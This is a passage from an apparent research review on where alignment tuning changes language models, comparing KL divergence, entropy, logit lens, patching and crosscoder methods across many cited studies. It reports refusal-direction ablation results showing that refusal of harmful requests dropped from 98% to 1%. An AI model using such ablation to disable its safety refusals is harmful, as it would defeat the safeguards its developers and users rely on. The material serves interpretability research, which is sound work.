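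*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) reports a median KL divergence of 0.40 bits per byte of text across 66 pairs of base and fine-tuned models. In a separate analysis, it uses the logit lens to treat each layer as its own model and finds a median of 3.0 bits per byte between neighbouring layers. By this measure, one layer typically changes the prediction more than fine-tuning does, though the layer figures vary enormously and include the lens's own errors. The paper doesn't combine the two analyses, so it doesn't show at which layer a fine-tuned model starts to differ from its base.

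Two studies compare how the internals of base and tuned models affect output tokens, but neither concerns refusal. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal directions representing a choice of tool lined up with the output matrix 1.5 to 1.9 times more strongly in tuned models than in base models, at the last layer used for steering. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared the attention heads involved in agreeing with a user's opinion in base and tuned Llama-3.1-8B. Of the ten strongest heads in the tuned model's early group, seven were also among the base model's top ten, as were nine of the ten in the late group. The ten early heads had more than twice the effect after tuning, averaging 0.116 against 0.051, so tuning seems to have strengthened mechanisms that the base model already had.

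One could compare the two models directly by running both on the same refusal and applying a lens at every layer, starting with the first token of the reply. Training a separate tuned lens for each model could create differences that come from the lenses, while a shared lens might fit the base model better. To examine this problem, Belrose and colleagues applied a lens trained on LLaMA 13B to its chat version, Vicuna 13B, and compared it with a lens trained on Vicuna itself.

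### Torsion and entropy in *MENTIS*

In *MENTIS*, Saha, Raina and colleagues (2026) present the main evidence against the link between uncertainty and change. They compare instruction-tuned models with preference-tuned versions and report that a measure called torsion is higher in low-entropy contexts. They take this to mean that preference tuning reorganises a model most where the context is structured, not where the model is most uncertain.

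Torsion measures how much a model's internal states rotate from one layer to the next. To calculate the main version, the researchers take the states of all T tokens in a prompt at two neighbouring layers, subtract the average state at each layer, and arrange the results as matrices C_ℓ and C_{ℓ+1}. Then

$$M_\ell=\tfrac{1}{T}\,C_\ell^{\top}C_{\ell+1},\qquad \text{torsion}_\ell=\Big\lVert \tfrac{1}{2}\big(M_\ell-M_\ell^{\top}\big)\Big\rVert_F$$

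Subtracting M's transpose from M removes the part that reflects stretching and leaves the part that reflects rotation. The measure gives one number per layer for the whole prompt, so it can't show which token's prediction changed.

For prompts about war, the correlation between torsion and "contextual entropy" was −0.164 in OLMo and −0.387 in Mistral. Both correlations are statistically clear, but neither directly tests whether token-level uncertainty predicts where alignment changes a model. Contextual entropy here is calculated from the contexts in which each word appears in the benchmark, not from the model's next-token distribution. The correlations also concern the level of torsion, not how much tuning changed it, and the same negative relation appears in the models before preference tuning.

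The more relevant comparison is between the change in torsion and contextual entropy across all 18 concepts in the benchmark. For OLMo, the correlation was −0.18 (p = 0.50), which is no evidence of a relation. The changes in torsion were tiny, between 0.002 and 0.008 on a base of about 0.98.

Two of the model pairs are also in doubt, because the appendix lists the same checkpoint as both the "before" and "after" model for Mistral, and likewise for Llama. Saha and colleagues found shifts below 0.0001 when they compared a model with itself, so the larger shifts they report for these pairs suggest that the list may be wrong. Until someone clears this up, the OLMo results are safer to use. None of the pairs includes a base model, so even a strong result would not have shown where the first stage of tuning made its changes.

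### How internal and output changes can disagree

Even if a better study found that internal directions turn most at confident positions, outputs could still change more at uncertain ones. Saha and colleagues define another quantity that illustrates this. Before and after tuning, they find the direction in which a small change to the internal state would raise a target token's log-probability fastest, and they measure the angle between the two directions.

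If we ignore normalisation, this direction at the last layer is W_U^⊤(e − p), where p is the model's distribution and e is 1 for the target token and 0 for the rest. The next table shows two invented cases with three possible tokens, where the first token is the target. We assume that the three rows of the output matrix are perpendicular, equally long and unchanged by tuning.

| | Confident position | Uncertain position |
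|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | (0.99, 0.009, 0.001) | (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) |
| After tuning | (0.99, 0.001, 0.009) | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) |
| Turn of the internal direction | 50° | 0° |
| KL(after ‖ before), nats | 0.018 | 0.19 |

At the confident position, tuning only swaps two very unlikely tokens. The direction turns by 50 degrees because those tokens determine the alternatives to the target, but a reader would almost never notice a difference. The output changes about eleven times as much at the uncertain position, measured by KL divergence, yet the direction does not turn.

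An angle also doesn't measure length. Before tuning, the arrow at the confident position is about 45 times shorter than the one at the uncertain position, so the same push along it has much less effect. Large internal changes at confident positions may still matter because later positions use those states through the attention heads, so a change that doesn't affect the next token can still affect a much later one.

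### Moving internal states from one model to another

Patching tests for such effects by replacing part of one model's internal state with the corresponding part of another's and letting the computation continue. Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, patched states from the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B into the base model, one layer at a time. The study used 80 pairs of responses that people had ranked for helpfulness and harmlessness to measure how much each patch raised the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The effect was concentrated around layer 8 of 16. Patching in random states had almost no effect, and neither did patching from the base model into the tuned one.

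Chaudhury concludes that alignment is localised in the middle layers, at least in this model. The small effects at late layers are puzzling, though. If the patch covers the response tokens, replacing the state after the last layer should nearly reproduce the tuned model's output. A small effect there would mean that tuning itself had done little for these preferences, yet a patch in the middle changed the score by about 160 on average. A regression meant to confirm the result also singled out layer 8, but with a negative coefficient, so larger differences between the two models' states went with smaller gains. One small model and 80 pairs are too few to support a general claim about where alignment happens.

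*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers more models and several kinds of behaviour. Patching between true and false statements showed that Llama-3.1-8B used facts at nearly the same layers and tokens before and after tuning, with correlations of at least 0.98. The direction that separates true statements from false ones also remained after tuning. A truth detector trained on the base model worked about as well on the tuned models as detectors trained on the tuned models' own states.

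Refusal changed much more. Du and colleagues computed a refusal direction by subtracting a model's average state on harmless prompts from its average state on harmful ones. They then removed this direction from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's states on harmful requests, or added it on harmless ones. The supervised fine-tuned model in the table is a separate version of Llama-3.1-8B, not an earlier stage of the Instruct model.

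| Source of the refusal direction | Harmful requests refused after removing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct model itself | 1% | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuned model | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's refusal direction had little effect on the Instruct model, but adding it made the supervised fine-tuned model refuse 85% of harmless requests. On its own, the base model refused 21% of harmful requests. So tuning seems to have built a largely new internal mechanism for a behaviour that the base model sometimes showed already. These results don't show whether the base model was confident about complying, because a new mechanism can settle a choice the model was unsure about or reverse one it was confident in.

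Du and colleagues also examined whether entropy neurons could explain tuned models' greater certainty. These neurons sharpen or flatten the whole next-token distribution without changing the ranking of tokens. The ten they identified in each model's last layer largely overlapped between base and tuned models and had similar weights, so these neurons do not appear to explain the difference. But a neuron with the same weights could still be more active in the tuned model, which a comparison of weights would not show.

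### Which internal changes account for the opening tokens

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) connects internal changes to KL at particular tokens. It uses a crosscoder, which is a dictionary of internal patterns, called latents, learned from two models at once. The crosscoder rebuilds each model's state from about a hundred active latents, each with one version for the base model and another for the chat model. If the base version is close to zero, tuning may have added that latent.

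The researchers trained crosscoders on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. They then took the base model's state at that layer, added the chat version of selected latents, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. The KL divergence between this hybrid's output and the chat model's measures how much of the chat model's behavior the selected latents fail to recover.

With no latents added, the KL was more than three times as high over tokens 2 to 10 of the response (the researchers left out the first) as over whole responses. This matches the early peak that Qi and colleagues found on harmful answers. However, the upper half of the network here always belongs to the chat model, so the figure is not the KL between the base and chat models.

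Replacing all the latents reduced the KL by 78% over the nine early tokens and by 59% over whole responses. The researchers also took the 3,176 latents that looked most specific to the chat model in their better crosscoder and split them in half by how specific they looked. Replacing the more chat-specific half cut the early KL by 50%, while replacing the other half cut it by only 6%. Over whole responses, the part of the chat model's state that the dictionary failed to rebuild mattered slightly more than the part it captured. Chen and colleagues' retrained output layer had a similar weakness: it imitated the opening of a chat answer better than the rest.

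About 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on template tokens, which separate the user's turns from the model's. Using the chat model's states at those tokens and the base model's everywhere else did as well as adding the most chat-specific half of the latents, or slightly better. Much of the difference in the first words of a reply therefore comes from states the model computed before it wrote anything. A KL peak at the start of a response shows where the output changes, but the internal change behind it can occur at an earlier position.

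The main measures answer different questions, and each can point to the wrong place.

| Measure | What it needs | What it locates | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | One model's output probabilities | Tokens where that model is undecided | Flags choices between equivalent wordings and misses confident predictions that training reversed |
| KL divergence | Both models' output probabilities on the same text | Tokens where their predictions differ | The internal change may lie at an earlier token, and the result depends on direction and on who wrote the text |
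| Logit lens | One model's internal states and output matrix | The layer at which a token takes the lead | Misses information in a form the output matrix can't read, and later layers may overwrite what it shows |
| Patching | Internal states from two models or two runs, and the means to replace them | Layers or positions whose states can change the output | Can create mixed states that neither model would produce, and a state that carries a change may not be where the change began |

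## Whether uncertain tokens carry values or only wording

Entropy, KL divergence and the logit lens can show where a model's predictions have changed, but not whether the change matters. Predictions change when a model starts writing "assist" instead of "help", and also when it starts answering "yes" to a moral question it used to answer "no". Distinguishing a change in wording from a change in values requires testing how a token affects the rest of the response.

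### A test for value-relevant decisions

A token choice is value-relevant if replacing the token with a plausible alternative changes what the finished response endorses, permits or does. To test a position, researchers would keep the text up to that point, insert each candidate token, and have the same model finish the response many times from each one. A judge who doesn't know which token was inserted would label each response, for example as supporting or opposing a policy, or as giving or withholding dangerous instructions. The choice at that position is value-relevant if the labels differ between tokens by more than chance. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) used this kind of resampling to study final answers, and it would work just as well for value judgments.

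The test needs many continuations per token. If about half the responses receive a given label, the difference between two tokens with 20 continuations each has a 95% margin of error of about 31 percentage points. With 200 each, the margin falls to about 10 points.

The same quantities show how much training changed the response at one position. Let B(v) and A(v) be the base and aligned models' probabilities for token v, and o(v) the share of continuations after v that receive the label. If one model writes all the continuations, the change in the label's frequency is

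$$\Delta=\sum_v\big[A(v)-B(v)\big]\,o(v)$$

Suppose training raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.5 to 0.9, "No" has the remaining probability, and 95% of responses support a policy after "Yes" but only 5% after "No". Support rises by 36 percentage points. If training instead raises the probability of "big" from 0.5 to 0.9 at the expense of "large", and 60% of responses support the policy after either word, support doesn't change. KL(aligned ‖ base) is 0.37 nats in both cases.

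By Pinsker's inequality, Δ cannot exceed the square root of half the KL divergence, so a position with a KL of 0.02 nats can shift the label's frequency by at most 10 percentage points. A low KL therefore rules out a large effect from that position, but a high KL is compatible with a small or large one. The base model's entropy sets no such limit, because training can reverse a prediction that the base model gave high probability.

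### Uncertainty about words and about meaning

Token entropy can be misleading because, as *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) points out, it mixes uncertainty about what to say with uncertainty about how to phrase it. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Farquhar and colleagues developed, measures only the first. It samples several answers to a prompt and groups those with the same meaning, usually by having a second model check whether each answer implies the other. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) defines it as the entropy of the answer's meaning, given the prompt:

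$$H_{\mathrm{sem}}=-\sum_{c}p(c)\,\log p(c)$$

where p(c) is the total probability of all answers with meaning c. The table applies the formula to three invented positions where the next token settles the meaning.

| Text so far | Next-token probabilities | Token entropy, nats | Semantic entropy, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This would be wrong, because the harm is" | "large" 0.5, "big" 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
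| "Is this acceptable?" | "Yes" 0.5, "No" 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| "Is this acceptable?" | "Yes" 0.45, "Certainly" 0.45, "No" 0.05, "Never" 0.05 | 1.02 | 0.33 |

The first two rows have the same token entropy, although the judgment is fixed in the first and completely open in the second. The third row has the highest token entropy even though the model is 90% likely to approve. Of its 1.02 nats, 0.33 come from uncertainty about the verdict and 0.69 from the choice between two ways of expressing it.

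Token entropy can also understate uncertainty about a response's meaning. An opening "I" may be predictable even though it could lead to either a refusal or an answer. Comparing semantic entropy before and after each token can show where the model settles on a meaning. The average drop is the mutual information between the token and the meaning, so it can't exceed the token's entropy. He et al. derived the same bound for rewards. A low-entropy token therefore can't resolve much of a base model's uncertainty about a moral question, but training can still change the model's answer at that token.

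Grouping answers by meaning is too fine for questions about values, because answers with different meanings can give the same verdict, as "No, it would hurt workers" and "No, it is illegal" do. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) group answers by verdict instead. They had GPT-4o label each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing on topics such as immigration. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the labels and agreed with 92% of them.

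Semantic entropy also cannot detect errors that a model makes consistently. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used it to separate wrong answers from right ones on TruthfulQA, with five sampled answers per question, and reported an AUROC of only 0.58. A model that always expressed the same objectionable opinion would have a semantic entropy of zero.

### Looking for behaviour where models disagree most

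An appendix to *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* describes the most direct attempt to infer differences in behaviour from token disagreements. The researchers had one model answer prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and ran a second model on the same answers. They scored each position by dividing the KL divergence between the models by the sum of their entropies, using the 20 most likely tokens. At the highest-scoring positions, they sampled 20 short continuations from each model and asked a language model to describe how the two sets differed.

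The differences between the two models were mostly in formatting. In one example, all 20 continuations from one model opened an equation with two dollar signs, and all 20 from the other opened it with one. In another, one model marked its headings with "##" and the other used bold text. The rest were mainly small variations in wording.

Dividing by entropy removes positions where both models are merely unsure, but it also lowers the ranking of value questions. A formatting mark that one model almost always uses and the other almost never uses scores about 40, as in the earlier example of a reversed near-certainty. When the base model is evenly split between "Yes" and "No" and training settles the answer, the score is less than 1. A search that keeps the top scores will therefore select many fixed conventions before any moral question that training settled, so the experiment tested few of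 the positions that a high base entropy would flag.

Its result is also narrow because the published examples compare two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite that were both already aligned. When the researchers compared whole responses, they again found mostly differences in formatting and presentation, including a rise in the use of tables from 0.7% to 13.9% of responses, so the two versions may not have differed in values. Everyday prompts also seldom bring out such differences, and short continuations can't show a consequence that appears several paragraphs later.

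The paper suggests that token-level methods may be inherently poor at finding abstract differences. A fairer test would use two models known to differ in something more important than layout. The paper includes such a pair, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a copy fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Comparing their whole responses revealed the harmful advice, although it appeared in only 3.4% of test cases. If a token-level search also failed on that pair, the negative result would be much stronger evidence against token-level methods.

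### Opinions and moral choices read from one token

When a model must answer with a single word or letter, the token it chooses is its answer, which removes most of the confusion between wording and meaning. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, gave Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version 20 business dilemmas, each with two options. In one, contamination in a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either keep producing or halt and find the source. Park sampled 50 answers per dilemma and counted how often each model chose the option that developers would be expected to favour, such as halting production.

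The base model chose that option 49% of the time on average, and the tuned model 89%. The base model favoured it in ten dilemmas, with an average probability of 0.58, so its probability in the other ten must have averaged about 0.40. The tuned model favoured it in nine of those ten. On these figures, tuning mostly settled questions that the base model had left open, though the averages could hide a few dilemmas where tuning reversed a firm preference.

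But the base model's choices may not have depended on the content of the dilemmas. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave three base models, including Llama-3.1-8B, survey questions on which demographic groups disagree. The models chose the first option listed on 95–100% of the questions. In Park's study, the favoured option was always labelled B, so a bias towards that letter or position would produce the same result as a moral leaning.

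A base model's preference for the first option listed can make an open question look settled. If the model gives whichever of two options comes first a probability of 0.95, the token entropy is 0.20 nats, which looks confident. But averaging the results over both orders gives each opinion a probability of exactly 0.5. Training that makes the model choose by content will then seem to have overturned confident opinions, when it only removed a preference for the first option.

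Liu and colleagues trained the Llama base model on different mixtures of Democrats' and Republicans' majority answers. Depending on the mixture, between 0% and 99% of the trained model's partisan answers matched the Democrats', so the base model's near-total preference for the first option did not determine its politics after training. Training also exaggerated the majority in the data. On rephrased versions of the party questions used in training, the models' imbalance was on average about 12 percentage points larger than the data's. When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, the imbalance stayed close to the data's. Single-token answers may therefore make a model look more one-sided than it would be after reasoning.

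Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, compared base and tuned versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B on items from American election surveys. The models answered each item with "Support" or "Oppose", and the researchers presented the two words in both orders to control for position. They dropped a fourth model, Mistral Nemo, because its base version always chose the first word. The other base models usually gave the same answer in both orders, with agreement above 0.85. These base models scored near the political centre, while their tuned versions scored close to strong Democrats.

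These base models were centrist because their liberal and conservative answers roughly cancelled out, not because they were undecided on each question. Most of their answers stayed the same when the order changed, so the shift after tuning probably included some real reversals, which one would not expect from Park's averages alone. The study recorded only which answer each model usually gave, so the base model could have given those answers 55% or 99% of the time.

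The training data suggest a milder change. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found that pretraining and post-training documents leaned the same way on every policy issue it examined, and differed only in how strongly. If base models absorb the leanings of their documents, tuning would more often strengthen an existing tendency than reverse it. However, a base model's one-word answer may not reflect those leanings, especially if it depends on the order of the options.

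The chat format can distort the aligned model's answers too. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared how much probability models gave to a rule-breaking option when they had to act and when they had to judge someone else. With no incentive to break the rule, the supervised fine-tuned version of OLMo-3 gave that option 1.9 percentage points less probability when acting than when judging if the prompt was plain text, but 3.3 points more if it used the model's chat template. A base model has no chat template, so researchers who want identical prompts for both models must test the aligned one in plain text, which can reverse the result it gives with its template.

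Recent aligned models rarely show much uncertainty on moral questions. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat often gave the two actions in a dilemma similar probabilities, while newer and larger models gave nearly all the probability to one action. An entropy monitor on a newer model would seldom flag a moral choice, however much people disagree about it.

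Full answers help show which stage of training changes a model's stances. Bhatia and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning caused most of the change. Training Llama-3-3B on WildChat raised the share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, while training it on another dataset, Alpaca, mainly raised support. Later preference tuning with DPO on a standard dataset changed stances on the three topics they report by at most 13 points. Preference tuning isn't always negligible, though, since another method, SimPO, raised support for climate action by 27 points.

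By contrast, DPO accounted for most of the fall in entropy in the Mistral-based models that Liu measured for *The Alignment Tax*. The two studies used different models, but together they suggest that a training stage can make a model much more certain of its words without changing its opinions much.

### Finding the tokens that decide an answer

Wang and colleagues call high-entropy tokens "forking tokens" because reasoning can branch there. Bigelow and colleagues use the same term for tokens that measurably change the outcome. They tested GPT-3.5 on 30 questions from each of seven tasks. At each position in an answer, they inserted every alternative token with a probability of at least 5%, generated 30 continuations for each, and recorded the final answers. They then looked for points in the text where the distribution of final answers changed suddenly.

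Such changes appeared in 63% of puzzles that involve joining the last letters of names, 43% of general-knowledge questions and 27% of school mathematics problems, but only 7% of stories and none of the coin-flip puzzles. Some forks were easy to understand, such as an actress's first name, which the rest of the answer depended on. Others looked trivial, as when the likely final answer to a mathematics problem depended on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or the word "by".

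This method can't show whether decisive tokens always have high entropy, because it never tries alternatives with a probability below 5%, so every position it tests has an entropy of at least 0.20 nats. It can find decisive tokens well below 0.672 nats, the cutoff for Wang and colleagues' top fifth of tokens by entropy, but it excludes the near-certain predictions that matter most for the claim about alignment.

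Thirty continuations also leave much noise. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on two 8-billion-parameter models with 200 continuations per alternative, and up to 1,000 for some questions. Most of the small fluctuations disappeared. The distribution of final answers stayed flat or drifted slowly over long stretches and changed sharply at a few points. But a flat stretch can still contain a token choice that determines the answer. If a model picks one token 95% of the time and that token always leads to answer A, while the other always leads to B, writing the usual token raises the probability of A only from 0.95 to 1.

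Other studies suggest that high-entropy tokens include many of the important choices but many more unimportant ones. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identified tokens that plan the next step of a solution. Most of them were among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, but fewer than 10% of the tokens in that group were planning tokens. Many of the rest only varied the phrasing. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a model uncertain between "company" and "company's". It uses entropy to shortlist positions, then substitutes tokens and generates continuations to see which positions affect the result.

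A shortlist based on entropy would still miss mistakes the model makes confidently. When He and colleagues compared tokens from right and wrong mathematical answers, the low-entropy tokens had almost identical entropy distributions in both, and only the high-entropy tokens were more common in wrong answers.

These studies concern tasks such as reasoning, general knowledge and storytelling, and none appears to have labelled continuations by the values they express. Researchers could feasibly do so for one pair of models if they tested only the positions where the models' top tokens differ. At Llama-2's rate of disagreement, a 300-token answer has about 67 such positions. Sampling 200 continuations from each model's token at each position, with an average length of 150 tokens, would take about four million tokens per answer.

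### How words of style can settle the substance

The shifted and replaced tokens are mostly greetings, connectives, paraphrases and layout, which supports the view that alignment mostly changes style. Resampling would probably confirm that most of these tokens individually have no effect on what a response endorses or permits.

A few of these tokens have a very large effect. Qi and colleagues prevented most of the base models' harmful responses by starting the answers with "I apologize". Those words contain no reasoning about harm, and "sorry" appears alongside ordinary greetings on Lin and colleagues' list of commonly shifted tokens.

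Counting the tokens that alignment shifts doesn't measure how much each shift changes the model's behavior. Suppose 23 tokens shift in an answer, of which 22 are synonyms and one is an opening word that turns compliance into refusal. About 96% of the shifts change only wording, but the remaining one accounts for the entire change in what the model does. The claim that alignment mostly changes style can therefore be correct as a count of tokens even when the main effect is on behavior.

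Some choices of style are also choices about values. If an answer about immigration opens with "This is a complex issue" and then takes no side, Bhatia and colleagues would label it neutral instead of supportive, and a user who asked for a recommendation wouldn't get one. A base model is often uncertain about how to begin, so an entropy threshold would probably flag that opening, but it would also flag a choice between "Hello" and "Hi".
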